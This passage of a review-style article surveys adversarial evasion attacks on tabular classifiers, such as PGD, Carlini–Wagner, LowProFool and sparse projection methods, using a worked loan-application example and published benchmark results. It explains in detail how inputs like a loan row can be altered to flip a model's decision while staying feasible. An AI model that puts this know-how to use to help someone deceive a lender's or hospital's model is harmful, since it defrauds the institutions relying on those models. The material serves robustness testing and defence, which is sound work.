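# Generating adversarial examples for tabular data under limits on sparsity, magnitude and feasibility

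## Adversarial examples for rows of a table

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to change a machine-learning model's prediction. Most research concerns images, where a change to the pixels too faint for a person to notice can make a model classify the image as a different object. Banks, hospitals and network operators mostly work with tables. Their models classify one row at a time (a loan application, a set of laboratory results, a summary of a network connection), using classes such as "accept" and "refuse". An attacker who wants a different result edits some of the entries and resubmits the row. Researchers call this an evasion attack, which changes the model's input but not the model itself.

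Developers run the same attacks against their own models to find out how easily the predictions flip. *Enhancing Machine Learning Robustness for Critical Industrial Systems* (Simonetto, 2024) describes such work at BGL BNP Paribas, a Luxembourg bank whose models flag suspicious transactions for manual inspection. These tests are of little use unless the bank could receive the altered rows in practice, and much of the difficulty of generating adversarial examples for tabular data comes from that condition.

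### The model and the row

A tabular classifier is a function h that takes a row x of d numbers and returns a score for each class. The class with the highest score is the prediction. With two classes, a single score is enough. For example, a lender might refuse a loan when the model's estimated probability of default exceeds a threshold. The function may be a neural network or a tree ensemble, which adds up or averages the outputs of many decision trees, as in XGBoost and random forests.

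The table's columns, or features, have different types. Income is continuous, the number of accounts is an integer, and the purpose of a loan is a category with no natural order. Models take numbers as input, so categories are usually one-hot encoded as a vector with a one in the position for the chosen category and zeros elsewhere. If the possible loan purposes are "car", "home", "medical" and "other", then "car" becomes (1, 0, 0, 0) and "medical" becomes (0, 0, 1, 0).

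Scaling then makes changes in different columns comparable. A change of 1 is negligible for income but large for the number of accounts, so each column is divided by its range in the training data or by its standard deviation. If incomes run from 0 to 200,000, a rise of 20,000 becomes 0.1 after scaling by range.

The example here is an invented loan application, modelled on records that the American lender Lending Club has made public. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) uses about 1.2 million of these records to train models that predict whether a borrower will repay.

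| Feature | Value | What can change |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 48,000 | any amount from zero up |
| Loan | 12,000 | any positive amount |
| Interest rate | 12% a year | nothing: the lender sets it |
| Term | 36 months | 36 or 60 only |
| Instalment | 398.57 a month | follows from loan, rate and term |
| Open accounts | 9 | whole numbers, at most the total |
| Total accounts | 10 | whole numbers |
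| Purpose | car | one entry from the form's list |
| Start of credit history | date on file | nothing |

Suppose the model rejects this application and the applicant looks for a version it would accept. The search method depends on the applicant's access to the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's internals and can compute its gradient, which measures how the score responds to a small change in each feature. A black-box attacker sees only the outputs, which may be scores or just the predicted class. Some black-box attackers query the model repeatedly. Others build a substitute model, attack that, and hope the altered row also works on the original. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge of the model, such as its architecture but not its parameters.

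### Measuring the change

The perturbation δ is the altered row minus the original row. Four norms measure its size, and they give different values for the same perturbation, such as δ = (0.3, −0.4, 0, 0) on four scaled features.

- ℓ0 counts the entries that are not zero, which gives 2. (Strictly speaking this is not a norm, but everyone calls it one.)
- ℓ1 adds up the absolute changes: 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7.
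- ℓ2 is straight-line distance: √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5.
- ℓ∞ is the largest single change: 0.4.

A sparsity limit bounds ℓ0, the number of changed features, while a magnitude limit bounds how far the values move, usually measured by ℓ1, ℓ2 or ℓ∞. In *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*, Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021) give the convention as ℓ∞ for continuous features, ℓ1 for binary features, and ℓ2 for a mixture of both.

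One-hot columns complicate limits on both sparsity and magnitude. Switching the purpose from "car" to "medical" changes one column from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1. As Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026) point out in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, this changes exactly two positions in the encoded row, though the applicant changed only one answer on the form. An ℓ0 figure is therefore hard to interpret unless the reader knows whether it counts encoded columns or original answers. The same switch has an ℓ2 length of √2, about 1.41, so an ℓ2 limit of 0.5 forbids every change of purpose unless the evaluator gives the one-hot columns a smaller weight.

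Keeping the norm of a change small makes sense for images because a slightly altered picture still looks the same to a person, so its correct label has not changed and the model's new answer must be wrong. In a table, even a small change can alter the correct label. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025), a systematic review, gives the example of an employment status that changes from "employed" to "unemployed". Only one feature has changed, but the applicant is now a worse risk, so a model that switches from acceptance to refusal is probably right.

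### The general problem and the feasible rows

Most of the attacks solve some version of one optimisation problem. Let y be the correct class of the row x, and let L be the model's loss, a number that grows as the model gives the correct class a lower score. The attacker looks for the perturbation that does the following:

maximise L(h(x + δ), y) subject to ‖δ‖₀ ≤ k, ‖δ/s‖ₚ ≤ ε and x + δ ∈ F

Here k is the largest number of features the attacker may change, s holds the scale of each feature, p selects the norm, ε is the magnitude limit and F is the set of feasible rows. The attack succeeds if the predicted class changes. Few attacks use all three limits at once. Setting k to d, the number of features, removes the sparsity limit.

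The problem can also be stated as finding the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction and leaves the row feasible. Simonetto's dissertation uses this formulation, and *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025) similarly minimises the ℓ2 norm, with penalties for broken constraints. A bank can use the first version to find out whether an attack exists within a given budget, and the second to find out how large a budget the attacker would need.

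Tables differ from images in the set F. An image stays valid as long as every pixel is within its range, so clipping the values is enough. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) makes this comparison and notes that a table mixes continuous, integer and categorical features, each with its own range. A feasible row has to satisfy three kinds of constraint.

A mutability constraint prevents the attacker from changing a feature, or allows changes in only one direction. The start of the credit history and the interest rate are examples. In the Lending Club data, Simonetto and colleagues treat 19 features as immutable because the lender controls them. An attack can easily satisfy such constraints by leaving those columns out of the search.

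A structural constraint concerns one feature's type, range or encoding. For example, the term must be 36 or 60, the number of accounts must be whole, and the purpose must be encoded as a valid one-hot block. Silva and colleagues list three ways such a block can be invalid: it has a value other than 0 or 1, more than one active category, or no active category.

A relation constraint links several features. Open accounts cannot exceed total accounts, so this applicant can claim a tenth open account but not an eleventh, unless the total rises too. The instalment obeys a stricter rule, which Simonetto and colleagues include among the ten relation constraints they found in the Lending Club data. With loan L, monthly rate R and term T in months, the instalment I is

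I = L · R(1 + R)ᵀ / ((1 + R)ᵀ − 1)

At 12% a year, R is 0.01. For 36 months, (1.01)³⁶ is 1.43077, so the instalment is 120 × 1.43077 / 0.43077 = 398.57. For 60 months, (1.01)⁶⁰ is 1.81670, and the same formula gives 266.93. An applicant who changes only the term, from 36 to 60, produces an impossible row, because a loan of 12,000 at 12% over 60 months must have an instalment of 266.93. A sparsity limit of k = 1 therefore rules out changing the term, at least if features that follow from others count towards the limit.

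Some relation constraints reflect facts about the world, and others result from how engineers build the table. In Simonetto's example of the second kind, a bank computes both the average and the maximum balance over six months, so the average in every genuine row is no higher than the maximum. An attacker can guarantee a consistent row by altering the underlying object, such as the transactions or the malware file, and letting the bank's or vendor's own software compute the row. But someone has to define the permitted alterations separately for each domain, so general-purpose attacks mostly edit the row directly and take the constraints as an extra input.

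*FraudBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that assess financial risk, requires positive transaction amounts, valid one-hot blocks and loan fields that agree arithmetically, because a row without them is an invalid financial record. A simple input check could reject such a row before the model scored it.

### Two attacks from computer vision

Many white-box attacks on tables descend from one of two methods for images. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, starts at the original row (or at a random point near it) and repeats one step:

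xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(h(xₜ), y)))

The gradient ∇ₓ L gives the direction in which changing each feature raises the loss. The sign function keeps only this direction, so every feature with a non-zero gradient moves by the same amount α. If the row is then more than ε from the original, the projection Π moves it back within that distance. After ten or a hundred steps, the attacker checks whether the prediction has changed.

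The Carlini–Wagner attack, which takes its name from Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, folds the two aims into one sum. Write a(x) for the model's raw score of the correct class and b(x) for the highest raw score among the other classes. In its ℓ2 form the attack looks for the δ that does this:

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · max(0, a(x + δ) − b(x + δ))

The first term keeps the perturbation small. The second is zero once some wrong class scores higher than the correct one, and the constant c sets their relative weight. Carlini–Wagner therefore searches for a small perturbation that causes a misclassification, whereas PGD maximizes the loss within a fixed distance.

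Neither method enforces any rule on the input except the range of the pixels. Suppose PGD takes one step on the loan application, with α set to 0.05 after scaling by range. The term has a range of 24 months, so it moves to 37.2 months, which the lender does not offer. If account numbers run from 0 to 40 in the data, a step is two accounts, and the applicant may end up with 11 open accounts out of a total of 8. The purpose becomes 0.95 "car" and 0.05 "medical". The instalment moves by a twentieth of its range in whichever direction raises the loss, regardless of the formula. Rounding afterwards does not solve the problem, because it returns the term to 36 months and the purpose to "car", which undoes part of the change meant to fool the model. PGD also ignores sparsity and tends to change every feature it is allowed to change.

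Simonetto and colleagues trained one neural network on the Lending Club data and another on CTU-13, a set of normal and botnet traffic from a university network, and ran plain PGD against both. PGD changed the prediction for 22.2% of 4,000 loan applications and for all 389 rows of the botnet data, but none of the altered rows satisfied the constraints. CTU-13 has 360 relation constraints, and the loan data contain equations. PGD changes each feature separately, so it will satisfy an exact equation only by accident.

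Some recent papers still attack tabular models without enforcing feasibility. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) applies five attacks to cybersecurity tables under an ℓ∞ limit alone, and notes that some network features are fixed functions of others, so an altered row may describe impossible traffic. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) lets the attacker change every feature and leaves mutability, type, range and cross-feature rules to future work. Results from such experiments are some evidence of how sensitive a model is, but much weaker evidence of what an attacker could do to it.

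Both methods also need a gradient, but a tree ensemble's score is flat except where it jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Attacks on trees have to search some other way or use the gradient of a substitute network.

### Counting successes

Attack success rate is the share of attacked rows for which the attack produces a wrong prediction. Robust accuracy is the share of test rows that the model still classifies correctly under attack. Dyrmishi and colleagues point out that the two add up to one only if the model classified every attacked row correctly before the attack.

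An infeasible output should count as a failed attack. If the attack returns a row that breaks a constraint, Simonetto and colleagues record the row as correctly classified. They also attack only rows from the class that a real attacker would want to escape, such as phishing addresses or refused loans.

Counting infeasible examples as successes can make an attack look much stronger than it is. Suppose a model classifies 900 of 1,000 test rows correctly, and an attack on those 900 changes the prediction for 300, but 120 of the altered rows are infeasible. That leaves 180 feasible successes, so the success rate is 180/900, or 20%, and robust accuracy is 720/1,000, or 72%. Without the feasibility check, the reported success rate would be 33% and robust accuracy 60%. Evaluations differ in whether they apply this check, which makes many published numbers hard to compare.

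### The field, and what divides it

Dyrmishi and colleagues searched the literature in February and March 2025 and kept 53 studies, which contain 61 distinct attacks. They date the earliest, IDSGAN, to 2018; it targeted systems that detect network intrusions. They identify LowProFool, from 2019, as the first general attack on tabular data. Of the 53 studies, 19 address security and 5 address finance, while 24 present their attacks as applicable to tables in general. Of the 61 attacks, 32 are black-box, 23 white-box and 6 grey-box, and only 21 have public code.

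Of the 53 studies, 44 address feasibility in some form, but only 13 enforce all three kinds of constraint: structural (38 studies), mutability (33) and relation (28). Breaking any one of these constraints makes a row impossible, so the count of 44 somewhat overstates how well the field handles feasibility. Eleven studies consider plausibility, meaning how likely the altered row is among real data. One of the norms serves as an attack objective in 34 studies, which the reviewers attribute to the influence of the image attacks and the lack of a standard alternative.

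Most of those studies predate tabular foundation models such as TabPFN and TabICL, which come pretrained and classify new rows using a set of labelled rows as context. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) reports that both TabPFNv2 and TabICL have poor robustness to evasion attacks.

Researchers still disagree about what should limit the attacker, and there are five views. The loan application shows fairly well how they differ. Suppose the applicant switches from a 36-month term to a 60-month term, the instalment drops to 266.93, and the model now accepts the application.

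The first view limits magnitude, and by that measure the perturbation is enormous because the term has crossed its whole range. The second limits the number of changed features, and only two have changed. The third requires the row to follow the rules of the domain, which it does because the bank offers the term and the instalment agrees with it. The fourth is based on the attacker's cost and gain. Choosing the longer term costs the applicant nothing up front but adds about 1,667 to total repayments, and in return the applicant gets 12,000 that the bank would otherwise have refused. The fifth requires the row to resemble real data, so the answer depends on how many real applicants with an income of 48,000 borrow this sum over 60 months.

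## Keeping the change small: limits on magnitude

Norms are the most common limit on attacks against tabular data, partly because researchers can compute them for any table without knowing the field it comes from, such as lending or medicine. Researchers can also compare two attacks by giving both the same limit ε. Norm limits are easy to enforce during optimisation. If a step takes the perturbation δ outside an ℓ2 limit, the attacker multiplies δ by ε/‖δ‖₂. With an ℓ∞ limit, the attacker clips the change to each feature separately. Some methods can also certify that no perturbation below a given norm changes a prediction, which would be hard to prove for an informal limit such as "changes a loan officer would overlook".

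The other argument for norms is that a small change to a row will probably leave its correct class the same. An applicant who earns 48,500 is about as likely to repay as one who earns 48,000, so if the extra 500 turns a refusal into an acceptance, the bank's model has a flaw. There are exceptions, such as a switch from "employed" to "unemployed", which can change the correct class. Reviewers are also less likely to notice a small change.

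All of this depends on what counts as small, and in a table that depends on the units.

### What the same ε permits

Suppose the attacker has an ℓ∞ limit of 0.1, so each scaled feature can move by at most 0.1. An evaluator can scale features by range, by standard deviation or by quantile, which replaces each value with the share of applicants at or below it. In the invented loan data, incomes run from 0 to 200,000 with a standard deviation of 35,000, and open accounts run from 0 to 40 with a standard deviation of 5. 30% of applicants earn at most 42,000, 40% at most 48,000 and 50% at most 55,000. For open accounts, 32% have at most 8, 40% at most 9 and 48% at most 10.

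| Scaling | Income of 48,000 can become | 9 open accounts can become |
|---|---|---|
| Range | 28,000 to 68,000 | 5 to 13 |
| Standard deviation | 44,500 to 51,500 | 9 only |
| Quantile | 42,000 to 55,000 | 8 to 10 |

An ε of 0.1 permits income to rise by 20,000 under the first scaling but by only 3,500 under the second. The number of accounts cannot change under the second scaling, because 0.1 of a standard deviation is half an account. Allowing one extra account would require an ε of 0.2, which would also double the permitted change in income.

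Scaling by the range is sensitive to outliers. One applicant with an income of 2,000,000 would stretch the range tenfold, and an ε of 0.1 would then permit a rise of 200,000. The standard deviation is less sensitive to such outliers, and quantiles are hardly affected by them. But quantile scaling can allow large changes at the top of the distribution, where an ε of 0.1 lets an applicant at the 90th percentile claim the highest income in the data. Published attacks use different scalings (CaFA, covered later, limits the largest standardised change), so two papers with the same ε may allow quite different changes.

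### Distances when some columns are categories

Scaling does not help with one-hot columns, where a switch between any two categories has an ℓ2 length of √2. If the form asked about education, a change from "secondary school" to "doctorate" would have the same length as a change from "secondary school" to "bachelor's degree". Under range scaling, raising an income from zero to 200,000 has a length of only 1, which is less than any change of purpose.

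Numbering the categories 1 to 4 would avoid the √2 but give them a meaningless order. *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2024) rejects numbering for this reason and suggests that researchers look at other distances. One is Gower's distance, which scores the change in each feature and averages the scores. A numerical feature's score is the change divided by the feature's range, and a categorical feature's score is 1 if the category changes and 0 if it doesn't. The loan application has nine features, so a new purpose adds 1/9, or 0.111, and 20,000 of extra income adds 0.1/9, or 0.011. Changing a category therefore counts as much as moving a number across its whole range, but all category changes still count the same.

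Another measure on their list, by Cost and Salzberg, does distinguish between switches, by comparing how often each category occurs with each class. Suppose 10% of car loans, 11% of home loans and 18% of medical loans default. The distance from "car" to "home" is |0.10 − 0.11| + |0.90 − 0.89| = 0.02, and from "car" to "medical" it is 0.16. This fits the original argument for small changes fairly well, since a short switch barely affects the expected outcome.

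*Towards Generating Adversarial Examples on Mixed-type Data* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) avoids a common scale by limiting the ℓ1 size of the changes to numerical features and, separately, the number of categorical features changed. It also limits a distance that reflects the correlations between features of both types. This third limit discourages rows such as the paper's example of an 18-year-old loan applicant whose family status changes from "child" to "parent".

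### LowProFool: making important features expensive

Even a well-scaled norm treats a change in income like a change in any other column. Ballet, Renard and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data*, argue that an expert reviewer, by contrast, checks the features that matter for the decision, so the attacker should change the others instead, even if the total change has to be larger. In their example, an applicant alters the number of pets instead of the salary.

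LowProFool, their attack, measures how noticeable a perturbation is by ‖v ⊙ δ‖₂, where ⊙ multiplies the vectors entry by entry and v holds a weight for each feature. The weight is the absolute correlation between the feature and the outcome in the data, rescaled so that v has length 1. For a target class t, here "accept", the attack looks for the δ that does this:

minimise L(h(x + δ), t) + λ‖v ⊙ δ‖₂

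The loss is for the class the attacker wants, so reducing it pushes the row towards acceptance. The constant λ sets the price of touching important features. The search goes as follows:

1. Start with δ = 0.
2. Compute the gradient of the whole sum and move δ a small step against it.
3. Add δ to the original row and clip each feature to the smallest and largest values in the data.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.
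5. Of all the rows along the way that changed the prediction, return the one with the smallest weighted norm.

The last step is needed because the search continues after the prediction changes, so the final row may be more noticeable than an earlier one.

Suppose income has a weight of 0.96 and open accounts a weight of 0.28. A rise of 20,000 in income is a change of 0.1 after scaling by range, and its weighted size is 0.096. Twelve extra open accounts are a change of 0.3, but their weighted size is only 0.084. So LowProFool would treat a jump from 9 open accounts to 21 as less noticeable than a rise in income from 48,000 to 68,000. I doubt many loan officers would agree, especially since 21 open accounts would exceed the 10 accounts the form lists in total.

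Ballet and colleagues attacked neural networks trained on four financial datasets, using 250 test rows from each. They mainly compared their method with DeepFool, an image attack that treats the model as locally linear and steps towards the nearest decision boundary.

| Dataset | Success rate, LowProFool / DeepFool | ℓ2 norm | Weighted norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 94% / 100% | 0.344 / 0.210 | 0.039 / 0.076 |
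| Credit-card default | 85.6% / 99.6% | 0.061 / 0.023 | 0.002 / 0.005 |
| Australian Credit | 96.8% / 100% | 0.710 / 0.500 | 0.210 / 0.263 |
| Lending Club | 94.4% / 99.6% | 0.124 / 0.107 | 0.014 / 0.024 |

LowProFool makes larger changes than DeepFool but puts more of them in features with low weights. This is roughly as expected, since LowProFool minimises the weighted norm and DeepFool does not. To judge whether the changes were small for each dataset, Ballet and colleagues also measured the distance from each original row to its nearest neighbour. The average weighted perturbation was 5.9% of that distance on the credit-card data, but about four times that distance on Australian Credit.

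The LowProFool experiments dropped every unordered category and treated whole numbers as continuous, so the only domain rule the attack enforced was each feature's range. The success rates are therefore weak evidence of how many feasible rows LowProFool can find.

### Projected gradient descent adjusted for correlation

Weights on single features cannot express that some features normally move together. Erdemir, Bickford and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations*, replace the usual limit ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε with

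‖Ωδ‖ₚ ≤ ε

where Ω is a matrix that the researcher chooses. Each iteration takes a gradient step as in ordinary PGD. If ‖Ωδ‖ₚ then exceeds ε, the attack multiplies δ by ε/‖Ωδ‖ₚ, which brings it back to the edge of the permitted region.

To account for correlation, they choose Ω so that ‖Ωδ‖₂ equals the Mahalanobis length √(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ), where Σ is the covariance matrix of the data. For example, suppose the numbers of open and total accounts are both scaled to a standard deviation of 1 and have a correlation of 0.8. Raising both by 0.1 gives a Mahalanobis length of 0.11, while raising one and lowering the other by 0.1 gives 0.32, although both changes have the same ordinary ℓ2 length, 0.14. The same ε therefore lets the two features move three times as far together as in opposite directions. This discourages a change that leaves eleven open accounts out of a total of ten but, unlike a relation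 constraint, does not forbid it.

If Ω is diagonal, the limit becomes a weighted norm like LowProFool's, but Erdemir and colleagues reverse the weighting and let the features most correlated with the outcome move furthest. If the correlations are 0.6 for income and 0.2 for open accounts, LowProFool penalizes a given change in income three times as heavily as the same change in open accounts, while Erdemir and colleagues let income move three times as far as open accounts.

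The two papers weight features differently because they focus on different people. LowProFool assumes an expert who knows which features predict repayment and checks those. It uses correlation with the outcome as a proxy for the expert's attention, but no actual expert looked at the altered rows. Erdemir and colleagues want to train models that resist attacks, so they weight features by where an attacker gains most, without assuming that anyone inspects the row. The Mahalanobis version suits an inspector, human or automatic, who notices unusual combinations of values. A bank that checks incomes against payslips but never verifies the purpose of a loan would need different weights, based on its own procedures.

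There is some evidence that adjusted limits come closer to what attackers do. Erdemir and colleagues trained separate networks on each kind of perturbation, keeping the average ℓ2 size about the same, for malware, credit-risk and spam data. In all three applications, the networks trained on adjusted perturbations better withstood attacks from other papers.

### What the attacks do to real tables

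He et al. propose seven properties of an imperceptible change. Four are measurable: distance, the number of changed features, deviation (the Mahalanobis length of the perturbation), and sensitivity, which divides each numerical change by the feature's standard deviation and sums the results. Sensitivity therefore gives more weight to changes in features that vary little. The other three require domain knowledge: immutable features stay fixed, values stay realistic, and linked features remain consistent with each other.

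They ran five attacks on five datasets and three kinds of model. PGD and the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step of size ε, had an ℓ∞ limit of 0.3. Carlini–Wagner, DeepFool and LowProFool tried to minimize the change. Against logistic regression on a diabetes dataset, the average ℓ2 distance was 0.19 for Carlini–Wagner, 0.27 for DeepFool, 0.75 for LowProFool and 0.78 for PGD. All of them changed nearly every numerical feature.

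The individual rows are more informative than the averages. One patient had a glucose reading of 86 and a body mass index of 30.2, and the model predicted no diabetes. Carlini–Wagner raised these values to 136 and 43.2, DeepFool to 159.5 and 49.0, and LowProFool to 199 and 67.1. Even the smallest of these perturbations produces a very different patient who is more likely to have diabetes, so the model's new prediction may well be right. LowProFool also changed exactly the two features that matter most to the model, which its weights should have discouraged. It gave a second patient the same two values, so probably only clipping kept them from going higher.

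In one row of COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants, DeepFool changed the age from 80 to 18 and the number of prior offences from 0 to 38, but left the age category at "greater than 45".

Another problem with the averages is that they include failed attacks. Carlini–Wagner had an average distance of 0.0001 against a linear classifier on German Credit but succeeded on only 18% of rows. He et al. left out combinations with success rates below 30%, which removes the worst cases, but an attack that fails on half the rows can still look more subtle than it is.

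*TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025), a later and larger comparison, ran FGSM, PGD, DeepFool, Carlini–Wagner and the basic iterative method (BIM, essentially PGD without the random start) on eleven datasets, eight of them purely numerical. The targets were logistic regression, a plain neural network and two transformers. It scaled numerical features by range and one-hot encoded the categorical ones.

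- **Proximity.** On Adult, a census dataset, the ℓ2 distance was at most 0.13 for Carlini–Wagner and 0.30 to 0.41 for DeepFool. For the three ℓ∞ attacks it was mostly between 0.64 and 1.96, and PGD reached 4.42.
- **Deviation.** Nearly all ℓ∞ perturbations on Adult were long enough in Mahalanobis terms to count as outliers, against 14–34% for Carlini–Wagner and 20–46% for DeepFool. On a breast-cancer dataset even those two reached 67–93%.
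- **Sensitivity.** Carlini–Wagner scored lowest almost everywhere. The other attacks followed no consistent pattern across datasets.
- **Share of changed features.** On numerical data the ℓ∞ attacks changed roughly 80–100% of features and DeepFool 17–80%. Carlini–Wagner mostly changed 50–74%, but only 5–28% on MiniBooNE, a physics dataset with 50 features.

The ℓ2 attacks clearly make smaller changes, but the size of the gap is uncertain. The benchmark gives 0.3 as the standard ε for the ℓ∞ attacks in these comparisons. With five features, that allows an ℓ2 distance of at most 0.3 × √5 = 0.67, yet the reported distance for PGD against logistic regression on the five-feature phoneme dataset is 1.27. The paper also lists the best ε for each setting, and for PGD in this setting it is 1. These values would also explain why PGD moved rows six times as far as BIM against one transformer on the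 breast-cancer data, where PGD's ε was 1 and BIM's was 0.1. PGD's large reported changes may therefore come partly from larger ε values.

Failed attacks also affect measures of magnitude. Against logistic regression on the phoneme dataset, Carlini–Wagner had a distance of zero because it returned the rows unchanged.

He and colleagues combine the four measures into one score and conclude that DeepFool best balances success against visibility. But the score is a harmonic mean, which depends mostly on the smallest values, and lower is better on these measures. An attack that scores 0.01 on one measure and 0.9 on the other three gets 0.04, which is a good score despite poor results on three of the four measures.

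### Why so many numbers change and so few categories

An ℓ∞ limit restricts only the largest change, so once one feature has moved by ε, the others can move by ε too without exceeding the limit. Suppose the loss has gradient (5, 1, 1, 1) and ε is 0.1. Moving the first feature by ε raises the loss by about 0.5, and moving the other three as well adds another 0.3. The step that raises the loss most therefore moves every feature that affects it.

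An ℓ2 limit applies to the combined size of the changes across features. The best step is proportional to the gradient, so it changes the first feature by about 0.094 and each of the other three by about 0.019. All four features still change, which is why the ℓ2 attacks in the 2024 study altered nearly every number. Under an ℓ1 limit, the best step would change only the first feature.

Magnitude limits usually leave categories unchanged because switching one takes a single large change. Under an ℓ∞ limit of 0.3, "car" can fall only to 0.7 and "medical" can rise only to 0.3, so rounding restores "car". No category can switch until ε reaches 0.5. In ℓ2 distance, the halfway point is 0.71 away, much further than Carlini–Wagner usually goes. He and colleagues note that FGSM, PGD and Carlini–Wagner never altered race or sex in their tests only because they could not, and that nothing in the attacks'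 design protects such features. DeepFool has no fixed limit, and against the neural network on Adult it changed race in 10% of rows and marital status in 17%.

PGD looks like an exception in the benchmark, where it changed about half of the one-hot columns. He and colleagues suggest that its projection helps it move through the categories. The random start seems a simpler explanation. It adds noise to every column, and clipping to the range from 0 to 1 removes about half of that noise. Whichever explanation is right, the resulting rows are infeasible. Adult has 8 categorical features spread over 99 columns, so switching the category of every feature would alter only 16 columns, or 16%. A share near 50% is possible only if the one-hot blocks are invalid.

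A gradient attack can produce valid categories by searching over probabilities. In M-Attack, Xu and colleagues' method, each categorical feature has a probability for every option, and the applicant's loan purpose starts as "car". The attack adjusts the probabilities and the numerical features together to raise the expected loss, with a penalty that grows as probability moves away from the original categories. It then draws several rows and keeps the best. Every draw picks one real category per feature, so the blocks are always valid. Xu and colleagues report stronger attacks than from changing the numbers and the categories one after the other, because a new loan purpose may help only alongside, say, a smaller loan.

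## Changing few features: limits on sparsity

An applicant who overstates their income needs a forged payslip, and forging one takes about as much work for an extra 5,000 as for an extra 500. Hiding an open account as well means defeating a separate check, such as the bank's query to a credit bureau. If most of the attacker's effort and risk depends on how many fields they falsify, a limit k on the number of changed features reflects that effort and risk better than a limit on distance. The count also doesn't depend on how features are scaled, so going from 9 open accounts to 10 changes one feature whether the evaluator divides by the range or by the standard deviation.

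Limiting the number of changed features also suits attackers who control only part of a row. *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains* (Sheatsley et al., 2020) makes this argument for network traffic, where attackers cannot control features such as round-trip times.

### Why the search is hard

With 30 features and k = 3, the attacker can choose one feature in 30 ways, two in 435 and three in 4,060, a total of 4,525 sets. The attacker also has to find the best new values for each set. If every feature is a category with ten options, that makes about 3 million different rows, which a computer can still check. But the number soon becomes too large to check. One dataset in this literature has rows of 20 log entries, and the attacker can replace each entry with any of 1,103 others. Changing exactly five entries gives about 2.5 × 10¹⁹ possible rows.

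*Attackability Characterization of Adversarial Evasion Attack on Discrete Data* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2020) describes the general problem as NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Practical attacks therefore use shortcuts, so a failed attack doesn't prove that no sparse adversarial example exists.

Gradient methods have trouble too, because the permitted region has gaps. If k = 1, the attacker may change either of two features by 0.2, but may not take the midpoint and change both by 0.1. An ℓ1 limit fills these gaps but doesn't guarantee that few features change, since each step may change a different one. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (Zhong, Huang and Liu, 2025) notes that strong ℓ1 attacks on images find perturbations that aren't sparse.

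Their experiments also suggest that choosing which features to change is harder than choosing how much to change them. They trained an image classifier on perturbations from a one-step attack that could change 20 pixels. The classifier then got 90.4% of images right under that attack, and its accuracy stayed at or above 69% when they shrank the changes. Its accuracy was zero under Sparse-AutoAttack, a combination of stronger attacks that had the same limit but changed different pixels.

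### Enforcing both limits at once

A gradient step can take a perturbation outside the permitted region, so the attacker needs a way to bring it back. Suppose a step produces the perturbation z, and the evaluator allows at most k features to change, with feature i changing by at most εᵢ. Projection replaces z with the permitted perturbation δ that minimises Σ(zᵢ − δᵢ)².

Each feature contributes to this sum separately. Leaving feature i unchanged costs zᵢ². If the feature may change, its best value is zᵢ clipped to the limit, which costs max(0, |zᵢ| − εᵢ)². Allowing the change therefore saves

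sᵢ = zᵢ² − max(0, |zᵢ| − εᵢ)²

The projection keeps the k features with the largest savings, clips them, and returns all others to their original values. Here is an example with k = 1:

| Feature | Proposed change | Limit | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.81 − 0.64 = 0.17 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 − 0 = 0.25 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.16 − 0 = 0.16 |

The projection keeps feature B and returns (0, 0.5, 0). Feature A has the largest proposed change, but its limit allows only a ninth of that change.

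Clipping first and then keeping the largest clipped change would also pick B here, but this method can choose the wrong feature. For example, if the proposed changes are 2.0 and 0.5 and the limits are 0.4 and 0.5, the clipped changes are 0.4 and 0.5, so it keeps the second feature. The correct projection keeps the first, because the savings are 1.44 for the first and 0.25 for the second.

Croce and Hein (2019), in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*, derived this projection for images. They count a pixel's three colour values as one unit by adding their savings. A one-hot block must also count as one unit, but clipping it would leave fractions of a category. The attacker can instead compare the original category with the best alternative. If the step leaves a value of b_old in the original column and b_new in the highest other column, switching saves 2(b_new − b_old). For example,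 if a step leaves the loan purpose at 0.3 "car" and 0.6 "medical", the switch to "medical" saves 0.6. This saving is then ranked against those of the numerical features to fill the k places. Numerical features with tight limits have small savings, so a switch will usually be chosen ahead of them unless the evaluator gives it a lower weight.

Croce and Hein used the projection in a version of PGD. They tested this attack on 500 images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and allowed up to ten changed pixels per image. A normally trained model's accuracy fell to 7.0%, compared with 57.0% under SparseFool, an older attack that uses the ℓ1 norm as a substitute for the count of changes. These 2019 results are for images, but the projection works for any numerical columns.

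This version of PGD can still get stuck changing poorly chosen features. Suppose k = 1 and income has already moved by 0.3. The next step proposes a change of 0.05 in the loan amount, which now matters more to the model. Income has the larger saving, so the projection resets the loan amount to its original value, and does so again after every later step. Larger steps or several random starts make this less likely. Zhong and colleagues likewise describe plain PGD as a poor optimiser under an ℓ0 limit.

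### Saliency maps

The Jacobian-based Saliency Map Approach (JSMA), an image attack from 2016, builds up the perturbation one feature at a time. It works as follows:

1. Compute how an increase in each feature would affect the score of the target class and the combined score of the other classes.
2. Keep only the features that would raise the first and lower the second.
3. Choose the feature with the strongest combined effect and change it by a fixed step θ.
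4. Repeat until the model predicts the target class or the number of changed features reaches its limit.

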